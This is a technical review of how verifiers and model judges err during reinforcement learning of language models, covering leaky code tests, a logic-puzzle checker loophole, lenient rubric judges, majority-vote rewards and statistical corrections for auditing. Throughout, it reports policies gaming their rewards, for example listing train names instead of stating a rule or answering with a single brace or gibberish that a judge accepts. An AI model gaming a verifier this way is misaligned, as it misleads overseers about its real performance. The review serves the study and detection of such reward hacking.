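Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied unintentional verifier errors. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. MBPP+, a later project, added about a hundred tests per exercise, which catch many wrong programs that the original tests accept. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 exercises, once with the original tests as the verifier and once with the extra tests instead. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses and the thresholds for success before collecting the data.

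Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and gave each exercise a leakiness score. Of the programs that passed the original tests, this was the share that failed the extra ones. The score predicted which exercises would have more accepted errors during training. Across 216 exercises, its rank correlation with the share of accepted rollouts that failed the extra tests was 0.80, and 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. In two other model families, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

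The errors were concentrated in a few exercises. On the 77 exercises that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of accepted rollouts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests of 18 exercises would remove about half of all accepted errors.

The share of accepted rollouts that failed the extra tests also hardly grew. In the Qwen runs, it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then trained two other models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, for 800 steps and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence because the design could reliably detect a rise of about 3.4 percentage points over the run. The Llama result is weak evidence because the test would miss a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

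This happened even though training rewarded errors. In about 12% of the Qwen groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to errors. But the errors did not converge on a common trick. On the exercise with the largest recurring error, the 55 accepted programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different from one another. The untrained models were also already making the same mistakes. Zhang looked at 11 exercises where one wrong output was repeatedly rewarded. On 9 of them, the untrained models' wrong programs that passed the original tests produced that output at least as often as the trained models' did.

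The selection calculation in the previous section predicts a flat share of errors among accepted answers for a single prompt. But that share is one minus precision, and it can stay flat while the false-positive rate rises. In the 800-step DeepSeek runs, the share of rollouts that genuinely passed rose by about 0.75 percentage points per 100 steps, or 6 points in all. If accuracy went from 35% to 41%, the tests accepted every correct program, and 15% of accepted programs were wrong throughout, the false-positive rate would have risen from 9.5% to 12.3%. Zhang's data are compatible with a drift of that size, which is still tiny compared with the change for near misses in arithmetic.

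Zhang's gold labels also had problems. A review of all 2,821 accepted errors from the Qwen runs confirmed only 47.6% as wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest included correct programs that the extra tests rejected, test inputs that the exercise did not allow, and timeouts. The estimate fell from 69% as Zhang refined the exclusion rules. Based on the final figure, the original tests' precision was closer to 93% than to 85%. Zhang also found no growth when counting only confirmed errors.

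The accepted errors had little effect on the models' accuracy in these runs. Training with the original tests produced a reward 8.4 points higher than training with the extra tests, but accuracy on new exercises was only 0.2 points lower, and Zhang could rule out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. The experiment covered only small models and short programs, and the longer runs reused the same 250 exercises.

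### A loophole that appeared halfway through

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger change with a checker for logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the policy's rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels. An answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name therefore passes, even though it contains no general rule.

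A stricter checker closes the loophole by renaming the trains before applying the rule, so that a list of names fails but a rule about red cars still works. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both runs with both checkers. In the run trained with the ordinary checker, the two scores were close until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the strict one levelled off, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the run trained with the strict checker, the gap stayed near zero.

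They report a difference in reward, which is related to the error rates as follows. With rewards of 0 and 1, and with a again standing for accuracy,

verifier reward − true reward = (1 − a)·FPR − a·(1 − TPR)

The first term is the share of all rollouts that are accepted errors, and the second is the share that are wrongly rejected. A rule that passes the strict checker should also pass the ordinary one, so the second term should be close to zero here. If an answer earns either all 10 points or none, accepted errors made up about 35% of rollouts by the end. The true reward could then be at most 6.5 out of 10, so precision was at most 65% and the false-positive rate at least 35%. At the start, both scores were nearly equal, so there were very few accepted errors.

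Each checker was used in only one run, so step 250 is at best a rough estimate of the timing. Helff and colleagues also compared two released models, Olmo 3 32B and a later version with more reinforcement learning. The first used the shortcut on none of 1,000 puzzles and the second on 13. This is consistent with longer training making the shortcut more common, but the numbers are small. The later model also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles (81% against 99%), so the models differed in more than their use of shortcuts.

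Across all the models tested, more than 90% of the shortcuts appeared on the harder half of the puzzles. Moving to harder prompts during training could therefore increase accepted errors even if the policy's behavior on any given puzzle stayed the same.

### Correct answers that rules reject

Mathematical answer matchers usually err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined whether this gets worse as models improve. They collected answers from four models to questions from four mathematics datasets and used GPT-4o for the gold labels, which agreed closely with human judgements. On answers from the strongest model, three common matchers had precision of about 99% or higher on every dataset, but their recall was lower. The Hugging Face matcher accepted 95% of that model's correct answers on the MATH dataset, 88% on the harder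 Skywork-OR1 dataset and only 47% on general science questions.

Recall was also lower for the two models that write long chains of reasoning than for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that the stronger models solve complicated problems that the others cannot, and that matchers often fail on the answers to those problems. For example, a binomial coefficient has several equivalent forms, and a matcher may recognise only one. This comparison does not show that recall falls as one policy improves during a run, because it is between different models, which may differ in writing style as well as ability.

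In their training experiments, models scored higher when fewer correct answers were rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the Hugging Face matcher averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a small language model to recheck rejected answers raised this to 57.3%. On science questions, where the matcher rejected more correct answers, a similar addition raised the score on a graduate-level test from 41.4% to 45.0%. The difference in mathematics did not shrink with longer training, so the rejections seem to have done more than slow the policy's learning.

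At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues also compared the verifier's reward with a reward based on GPT-4o's judgement, using 1,000 training questions. The two rewards stayed close throughout for the rule-based matcher. This is good evidence against a large rise in accepted wrong answers, but a change in recall would be harder to detect. At 60% accuracy, a fall in recall from 97% to 92% widens the gap between the rewards by only 3 points, and a small rise in accepted wrong answers could offset that.

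These results look inconsistent with the arithmetic experiments, in which policies quickly learned to avoid false negatives. The difference is probably whether the policy can write the correct answer in another form that the verifier accepts. A policy can stop using a LaTeX bracket, or even a language, and still give the same number. Gupta and Joshi mention a real case of this, in which policies learned to put their answers in the box format that a matcher expects. But if the correct answer is a long expression and the matcher cannot recognise any version the policy might write, the policy cannot learn to avoid the false negative. The matcher's recall can then fall as the policy solves more problems of that sort.

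### Reach, rarity and time

False positives spread when the policy can learn to produce them repeatedly. The verifier accepts a list of train names on every puzzle, and the word "Certainly" on every math problem. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ between exercises, so a wrong program that earns a reward on one exercise does little to help the policy on another. This may be the main reason Zhang saw no growth in false positives, though Zhang's experiment did not test it directly.

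Some verifier errors are hard for the policy to exploit even when they follow one simple rule. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range. The false-positive rate stayed below 30% in most runs but rose to about 50% in some runs with a wider range. Ranges around 300 were also easier to exploit, because the policy's answers settled near that length even with a perfect verifier. The policy did not exploit the trigger "python" when it brought an undeserved reward only half the time, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

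A loophole that is easy to use can still take a long time to appear if it is rare at first. Suppose 0.1% of the policy's wrong answers use it, and training increases the odds by 3% per step. The share is about 2% after 100 steps, 8% after 150, and 62% after 250. An audit of 200 wrong answers would most likely find none at the start and about four at step 100. Real growth isn't this regular, but the example shows how a run could look healthy for half its length and then change quickly, as the logic-puzzle run did.

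Training lengths are hard to compare across experiments because a "step" can mean very different amounts of training. Egashira and colleagues used 256 rollouts per step and Huang and colleagues used 8,192, so the 50 steps in which the near-miss error became dominant used fewer rollouts than two of Huang and colleagues' steps. The absence of growth after 800 steps is evidence about that model, those exercises and those training settings, but weaker evidence about runs in general.

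### Whether drift is still a hypothesis

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 and conclude that drift in verifiers with a trusted answer key or test suite is still a hypothesis. They write that learned verifiers clearly lose accuracy as the policy changes, but that the main evidence for drift in programmed verifiers comes from tests of a different kind of verifier outside reinforcement learning. They recommend that every study report false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

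That is too cautious about false positives. The arithmetic experiments measured the rates directly during reinforcement learning, using a checker that had an answer key, and the rates moved almost as far as they could. Those experiments don't show how often this happens with errors that nobody planted. The logic puzzles are one such case, since checking a rule against the given examples is a standard way to score this kind of task. The survey includes that result as a gap between two rewards, but the gap also implies a large rise in the false-positive rate. In the MBPP runs, another natural case, little changed. These two cases show that drift can occur without planted errors, but they are far too few to estimate how common it is.

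The survey's caution about false negatives seems right. The only changes measured within a run come from rules that researchers invented, and in those cases the false-negative rates fell. The evidence that recall gets worse as ability increases comes from comparing separate models or separate sets of problems. Gold labels like those Huang and colleagues collected at each checkpoint could settle the question for an ordinary matcher, if someone reported recall and the false-positive rate separately instead of the average reward.

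## Measured changes in model judges and reward models

A model judge or reward model learns its standards from training examples, so it can misjudge unfamiliar answers. In most training runs where researchers measured its accuracy, its verdicts became less accurate as the policy changed. The main exceptions are runs where the judge was much stronger than the policy.

Some judges receive an answer key and only check whether an answer matches it, much like a programmed checker. Others have no key and must determine whether the solution is right.

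### Errors that are harder to see

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges that had no answer key. They had each of 15 language models write solutions and judge the solutions of all 15. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. All had known answers, which made gold labels easy to obtain.

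The judges' recall was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest writers, but they caught a smaller share of stronger writers' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, a change that might not show up in precision because stronger writers also get more answers right. The same pattern appeared in all three subjects and for nearly all judges. The comparison used only problems on which every writer had produced at least one wrong answer, so the fall can't simply reflect strong models failing on different problems.

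Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the kinds of mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, and a judge can reject such a solution without solving the problem. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the result reads like a correct solution. When the researchers had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in solutions from stronger models.

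Wrongful rejections depended more on the problem than on the writer. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a judge that got a hard problem wrong would reject a correct solution to it. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved this kind of mistake. The rejection rates of 0.6% and 49.0% that Gupta and Joshi cite for the easiest and hardest problems come from the same study.

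The experiment compares different models and does not follow one model through training. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in family, writing style and ability. The judge in the example also belongs to the same family as the stronger writer, so part of the fall may occur because the two models miss the same errors. Zhou and colleagues mention concurrent work in which judging across families was particularly effective. None of the writers had been trained against these judges, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy is also rewarded for whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

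### A better test score and a worse training run

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who tested the mathematical matchers, also trained policies against model judges in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. They combined a matcher with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, which received the answer key and checked only the answers that the matcher had rejected. To improve the judge, they fine-tuned it to reason more briefly. On a fixed set of rejected answers, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%, so an audit before policy training would have favored the fine-tuned version.

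At each saved checkpoint, the researchers compared the verifier's reward with one based on GPT-4o's judgement. With the fine-tuned judge, the two rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's, benchmark accuracy dropped, and the run eventually collapsed. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. The run with the original judge showed no such gap.

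A developer who looked only at the best checkpoint of each run would have missed the problem, because the best scores with the two judges were within 0.2 points of each other.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of bogus answer on a range of judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted answers made of empty symbols more often than the original did (29.5% vs. 23.6%), and also answers with a misleading opening (35.0% vs. 21.7%). But it accepted gibberish about half as often (10.6% vs. 20.8%). Even so, the policy trained against the original judge did not start writing gibberish. Whether a judge's weakness affects a training run also depends on whether the policy ever writes that kind of answer, which an attack test does not measure.

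Whether a policy collapses depends partly on the random seed. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists an experiment with a yes-or-no judge on mathematics problems in which five of ten seeds collapsed, so a developer who ran only one seed would have had an even chance of seeing no problem. Most of the collapsed policies ended up giving empty answers, and this behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

### Fixed and updated reward models

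Reward models can also lose accuracy gradually. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) describes a method, PRIME, that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming with two rewards. One comes from a program that checks the final result. The other comes from a reward model that scores every token, the small unit of text that a language model writes at each step. The score of token y_t is

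r(y_t) = β · log( π_φ(y_t | earlier tokens) / π_ref(y_t | earlier tokens) )

where π_φ is the reward model, itself a language model, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β is a constant. The token scores add up to a score for the whole answer. Training adjusts π_φ until this total predicts whether the answer passed the program's check, so the method needs a label for each answer but not for each step of the reasoning.

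During training, the researchers paired correct rollouts with wrong ones and measured how accurately the reward model told them apart. A reward model trained beforehand and then kept fixed had high accuracy at first but gradually lost it, which they attribute to distribution shift. Reward models that they kept updating on the policy's latest rollouts became more accurate. This suggests that the later pairs could still be told apart, although each reward model was grading a different policy by then. The measure has no acceptance threshold, so it can't be converted into precision or recall.

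The reward model's starting point also mattered. One reward model had already trained on 500,000 answers from Llama and Qwen models. Another was a plain copy of the starting policy, which at first gave every token a score of zero. With updates during training, the plain copy worked much better. The researchers conjecture that learning only from the policy's own rollouts helped.

The updates needed no extra labels because the program had already checked every rollout. Developers who use a reward model because they have no such program still have to pay for gold labels, even if they retrain at intervals, such as weekly, or reweight the labels they have.

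### Weak and strong judges of a rubric

For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each criterion in a rubric as met or unmet. In each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The stronger judge agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

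Every 25 iterations, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint, using 300 test prompts per subject. They then calculated what share of these, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected:

| Judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

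With the weak judge and medical questions, the rates for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, almost the same as for the smaller policy.

This measure counts only the criteria that the judge newly credits, so it differs from one minus precision. It can rise even when new errors arrive at a constant pace. Suppose the judge wrongly credits six new criteria in every period, while the number that the policy newly satisfies falls from ten to four as learning slows. The wrong share of newly credited criteria then rises from 38% to 60%. In the weak-judge runs, however, the judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. A drop in wrongful rejections could explain only a little of that climb, because they affected just 4–7% of criteria at the start. Wrongly credited criteria had therefore probably become more common overall.

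Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, are consistent with this. The policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types of error. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated, and in 29.4% it accepted related content that missed the specific point. These proportions hardly varied over training or between the judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Sorting accepted errors by type can expose a spreading loophole, but here it would have shown an auditor almost no change.

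The paper also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program calculates how much less likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, this signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak judge's reward never indicated that training should stop.

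Each configuration had only one random seed, and the panel consists of models that may share some of the judges' mistakes. The rubric can also be a poor standard. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. An audit that took its gold labels from the rubric would have missed this decline.

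### Majority votes

Some training methods reward agreement among the policy's own answers and need no separate judge. In majority voting, the policy answers a problem several times, and every rollout whose final answer matches the most common one earns a reward. An auditor can't rerun this verifier on one stored answer, because the verdict depends on the other answers in the group.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. They tracked reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key. In terms of the usual rates,

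reward accuracy = a·TPR + (1 − a)·(1 − FPR)

where a is again the policy's accuracy. At first the model did as well on three benchmarks as one trained with the answer key, or better. With further training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell. Better settings only delayed this, and even with the most stable ones the run collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

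An invented example shows why the early gains and the loss of reward accuracy can go together. Suppose the majority is right on half of the problems, and 60% of the answers to those are correct. On the other half, 40% of answers agree on a wrong value, 10% are correct, and the rest are scattered. Now suppose training makes the policy always give the answer that was most common at the start:

| | Before | After |
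|---|---|---|
| Policy's accuracy | 35% | 50% |
| Reward accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 31% | 100% |
| Precision | 60% | 50% |

The policy has improved even though the verifier now accepts every wrong answer. He et al. prove that training leads to this end point if the most common answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. They also trained on four problems one at a time, and the most common answer's share of rollouts rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

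That process alone would leave accuracy at 50%, so the later collapse needs another explanation. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces it to parameters that push all answers in the same direction, for example towards a favorite number. Every problem reinforces such a parameter, while a parameter that matters for only one problem is reinforced only by that one. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem. This fits an experiment by He and colleagues, in which training over 600 steps was stable with 128 problems or fewer but not with 512 or more.

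Reward accuracy also depended heavily on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was close to zero by step 200, so the vote gave almost every rollout the wrong reward. With a version of the model first trained on worked examples of reasoning, reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout.

Low reward accuracy didn't always do harm. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps it was never right, so the verifier's precision on those problems was zero. The policy still improved on two separate mathematics benchmarks.

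Reward accuracy can also recover. In another experiment, the model judged its own solutions to number puzzles, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then rose again and settled above 50%, while true performance kept improving. A single audit at step 200 would have understated the reward's later accuracy.

### A judge that stayed accurate for 100 steps

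The most detailed evidence against drift comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge has 26.1 billion parameters and no answer key. It gives a probability p that the final answer is correct, without writing out any reasoning. They ask it each question twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in opposite orders, and average the results. They then adjust the probability:

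r = σ( A · log(p / (1 − p)) + B )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. The constants A and B were fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models and kept fixed during training. The aim is calibration, so about 80% of answers with a reward of 0.8 should be correct.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps, generating eight answers to each of 32 mathematics problems per step, or 25,600 rollouts in all. A program checked every rollout against the answer key, but the result did not affect the reward. Throughout the run, the average reward minus the policy's true accuracy stayed between −0.04 and −0.06, so the judge's rewards were slightly too low on average and it did not become more lenient. Its calibration error, the average difference between the predicted and actual share of correct answers, was 0.074.

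The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems also rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, nearly matching the 76.9% reached by a run that used the answer key. A run with random rewards reached 72.8%.

A steady average gap can hide errors that cancel out. The share of wrong answers that the judge marked correct is a more direct measure of its error, and it stayed at 9–10% in a second run of 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed.

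However, the judge was overconfident on these hard problems. Its average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct. With a threshold of 0.5, it recognized 65% of the correct answers, which implies a precision of about 58%. The gap between its average probability and the fraction of correct answers was +0.11 here and about −0.05 in the main run. Changing the problems moved this gap far more than 100 steps of training did, so the judge could become overconfident if a run switched to harder problems halfway through.

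A short run with a small policy can show that a judge calibrated on other models' answers stays calibrated on a new policy's answers, and that the policy doesn't quickly find an exploit. It can show little about rare exploits, because one that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would probably not appear in this run's 25,600, and training couldn't reinforce it. The run used about as many rollouts as three of Huang and colleagues' training steps, and their fine-tuned judge stayed reliable for about 450 steps.

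The judge's special design may not explain the steadiness, either. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy with a more conventional judge, built on the same model and adjusted in the same way. Its calibration error was nearly twice as large, at 0.141, but its gap also stayed fairly narrow in range, from −0.09 to −0.13. Both judges had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, and Zhou and colleagues found that weak writers' errors are the easiest to catch. The experiment also used a single random seed, covered only mathematics, and tested a judge built by Agnihotri and Kapoor's company.

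Mahmoud and colleagues' strong judge stayed stable for longer, but it too graded a policy much weaker than itself. The researchers paired their larger policies only with the weak judge. A more demanding test would be to train a policy about as capable as its judge for 1,000 steps or more, with several random seeds. On mathematics problems with known answers, a program could again check every rollout with very little compute.

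## Correcting for a changed share of correct answers

When no program can check every rollout, a developer in the middle of a run can use a correction from epidemiology to estimate the current policy's accuracy and the verifier's precision without new gold labels. The correction combines gold labels from the last audit, which covered an earlier policy, with the verifier's verdicts on any number of current rollouts. It works if the verifier's recall and false-positive rate haven't changed since the audit, but reinforcement learning tends to change both.

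### Solving for accuracy

In terms of accuracy a, recall (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR), the verifier's acceptance rate is

p = a·TPR + (1 − a)·FPR

The developer can read p off the training log and take TPR and FPR from the old audit. That leaves one unknown:

a = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Precision is then a·TPR / p. The formula for a is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

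In the invented run from earlier, the initial audit found a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4.9%. Suppose the verifier's errors are random and the acceptance rate has since risen to 64.5%. The estimated accuracy is then (0.645 − 0.049) / (0.900 − 0.049), or 70%, and the estimated precision is 0.70 × 0.90 / 0.645, or 98%, both of which are correct.

The formula assumes label shift, meaning that only the share of correct answers has changed. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate this with a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. If pneumonia and healthy lungs each look the same on an X-ray in both months, the classifier's error rates stay the same, so the rise must come from more pneumonia.

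Their method, black-box shift estimation, extends the formula to any number of classes. Suppose a judge sorts answers into correct, partly correct and wrong. The old audit gives a 3 × 3 table C, where each entry is the share of audited answers with a given verdict and a given gold label. Let μ be the list of current verdict shares, and let w say how many times more common each true class is now than at the audit. Label shift implies

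μ = C·w, so w = C⁻¹·μ

Multiplying each entry of w by that class's old share gives its current share. With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The audit must contain examples of every class, and C must be invertible, which it isn't if the judge can't distinguish two of the classes.

### Why a weak verifier makes the estimate noisy

The denominator TPR − FPR is Youden's J. When accuracy rises by one point, the acceptance rate rises by only J points. The formula divides by J to recover the change in accuracy, which also multiplies any error in p by 1/J. A one-point error in p therefore shifts the accuracy estimate by about 1.2 points when J is 0.85 and by 20 points when J is 0.05.

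Errors in the old rates get the same treatment. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the estimate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + a²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − a)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ] / J²

where n is the number of current verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the audit. Verdicts are cheap, so the first term can be made negligible. Suppose the audit labelled 500 rollouts from the starting policy, 100 of them correct. At a current accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. For a verifier with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, it is about 18 points.

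In the first of those cases, nearly all the variance comes from the 100 correct answers. An audit early in training finds few correct answers, but the recall estimated from them matters more as the policy improves.

Lee and colleagues also ask whether using the same number of labels to measure accuracy directly would give a more precise estimate. When recall equals one minus the false-positive rate, their result implies that the corrected estimate can be more precise only if J is above about 0.71. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between models' answers, was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. However, the labels in an old audit already exist, so reusing them requires no new labeling.

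The smallest singular value of C plays the role of J when there are more than two classes. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades and favored the middle ones. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when the true number was 250. Correcting with 200 labelled papers brought the average down to 265 but raised its standard error from 2.4 papers to 11.8.

### What each correction holds fixed

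Every way of reusing an old audit assumes that some number hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues compare five estimates of accuracy:

- the raw acceptance rate, which uses no audit
- the accuracy found in the old audit
- the acceptance rate minus the amount by which it overstated accuracy in the audit, which is the approach of prediction-powered inference
- an estimate that reuses the old precision, together with the share of rejected answers that were correct
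- the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which reuses recall and the false-positive rate.

One simulation used a judge with fixed recall and false-positive rate, held current accuracy at 50%, and varied accuracy in the labelled set from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, checked the result on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Their own method, continuous calibration, uses labelled examples to learn the average gold label for each judge score. Like the fourth estimate, it assumes that answers with the same verdict are equally likely to be correct in the labelled and test sets. They varied the share of positive labels in the labelled set and kept the test set's share at about 51%. The average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed under 0.007. Continuous calibration was off by −0.14 when the labelled share was 30% and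 by +0.14 when it was 70%. With no shift, however, continuous calibration was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan–Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, likewise prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen when the audited and current answers come from the same distribution.

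All of these robustness tests create label shift by design. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge whose rates never change, and Landesberg and Narayan changed the mix of positive and negative examples without changing the examples themselves. Lipton and colleagues did much the same with images of digits and everyday objects. The experiments confirm that the correction works when its assumption holds, but they don't test whether training produces label shift.

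### What training does to the two groups

The table applies the five estimates to the three versions of the invented run. All start from the same audit, and true accuracy is 70% in every column.

| Estimate of accuracy | Random errors | Loophole spreads | Selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 64% | 76% | 85% |
| Old accuracy | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate minus old overstatement | 63% | 74% | 83% |
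| Old precision reused | 54% | 63% | 70% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | 83% | 94% |

When the loophole spreads to 40% of wrong answers, the acceptance rate is 75.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives an accuracy of 83% and a precision of 99%, but the true values are 70% and 83%. The raw acceptance rate is closer to the true accuracy than the corrected figure is.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the mistake. In the notation used here, the estimate exceeds the truth by

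[ a·(TPR now − TPR then) + (1 − a)·(FPR now − FPR then) ] / J then

In the example, recall hasn't changed, so the excess is 0.3 × (0.418 − 0.049) / 0.851, or 13 points. The formula treats any rise in the acceptance rate as a rise in the share of correct answers, even when the policy has learned to produce errors that the verifier accepts. Selection tends to raise both recall and the false-positive rate, and a rise in either inflates the estimate.

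The precision estimate has a worse problem. Substituting the formula for a gives

estimated precision = (TPR / J) · (1 − FPR / p)

With the old rates fixed, this can only rise when p rises. If reward hacking raises the reward while correctness falls, the method would therefore show precision improving.

In the last column, Rogan–Gladen is off by 24 points, while reusing the old precision gives exactly the right answer. Idealised selection on one prompt leaves the share of correct answers unchanged among both accepted and rejected answers, as the fourth estimate assumes. Label shift suits medicine because a disease causes its symptoms and an outbreak doesn't alter them, whereas in reinforcement learning the verdict determines which answers become common. Reusing the old precision does not always work well, though. It does worst of the audit-based corrections when errors are random, and precision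 can also fall in real training or when prompts are pooled.

The arithmetic runs by Egashira and colleagues are a harder test of the correction, because their verifier with a 10% tolerance ended up accepting almost everything. With a true-positive rate of 1 and a share of accepted answers, p, close to 1, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an accuracy near 100% for almost any false-positive rate measured earlier, although the two policies were right only about 69% and 54% of the time.

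The formula sometimes gives an impossible answer. If neither rate has changed, p must lie between the old FPR and the old TPR. In the invented run, selection eventually raises the acceptance rate above 90%, which would imply an accuracy above 100%. Lee and colleagues clip their intervals at 0 and 1, and Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. That makes sense when the cause is sampling noise. During training, a value well outside the range is evidence that the rates have moved, so a developer should investigate it before clipping it. The 75.5% in the example is a possible value, so this check would not flag it.

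### The judge-invariance assumption

Evaluators of language models make the same assumption when they measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct another model's score. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) calls this assumption judge invariance and tests it on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right choice. Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, then used them to correct the scores of both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B.

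On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, recall was 99% for Qwen's answers but 75% for Gemma's, and J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, but the raw verdicts gave 69.9% and the corrected figure was 24.4%. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the corrected comparison put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Two checkpoints of one policy are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but training has rewarded the later checkpoint for what the verifier accepts, which is a difference that Gemma and Qwen don't have.

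Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and distrusting shared error rates when the difference between the two values is clearly not zero. But a small difference doesn't justify trusting them. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. If recall and the false-positive rate both rise by 5 points during a training run, J doesn't change, but the accuracy estimate in the invented run would be almost 6 points too high.

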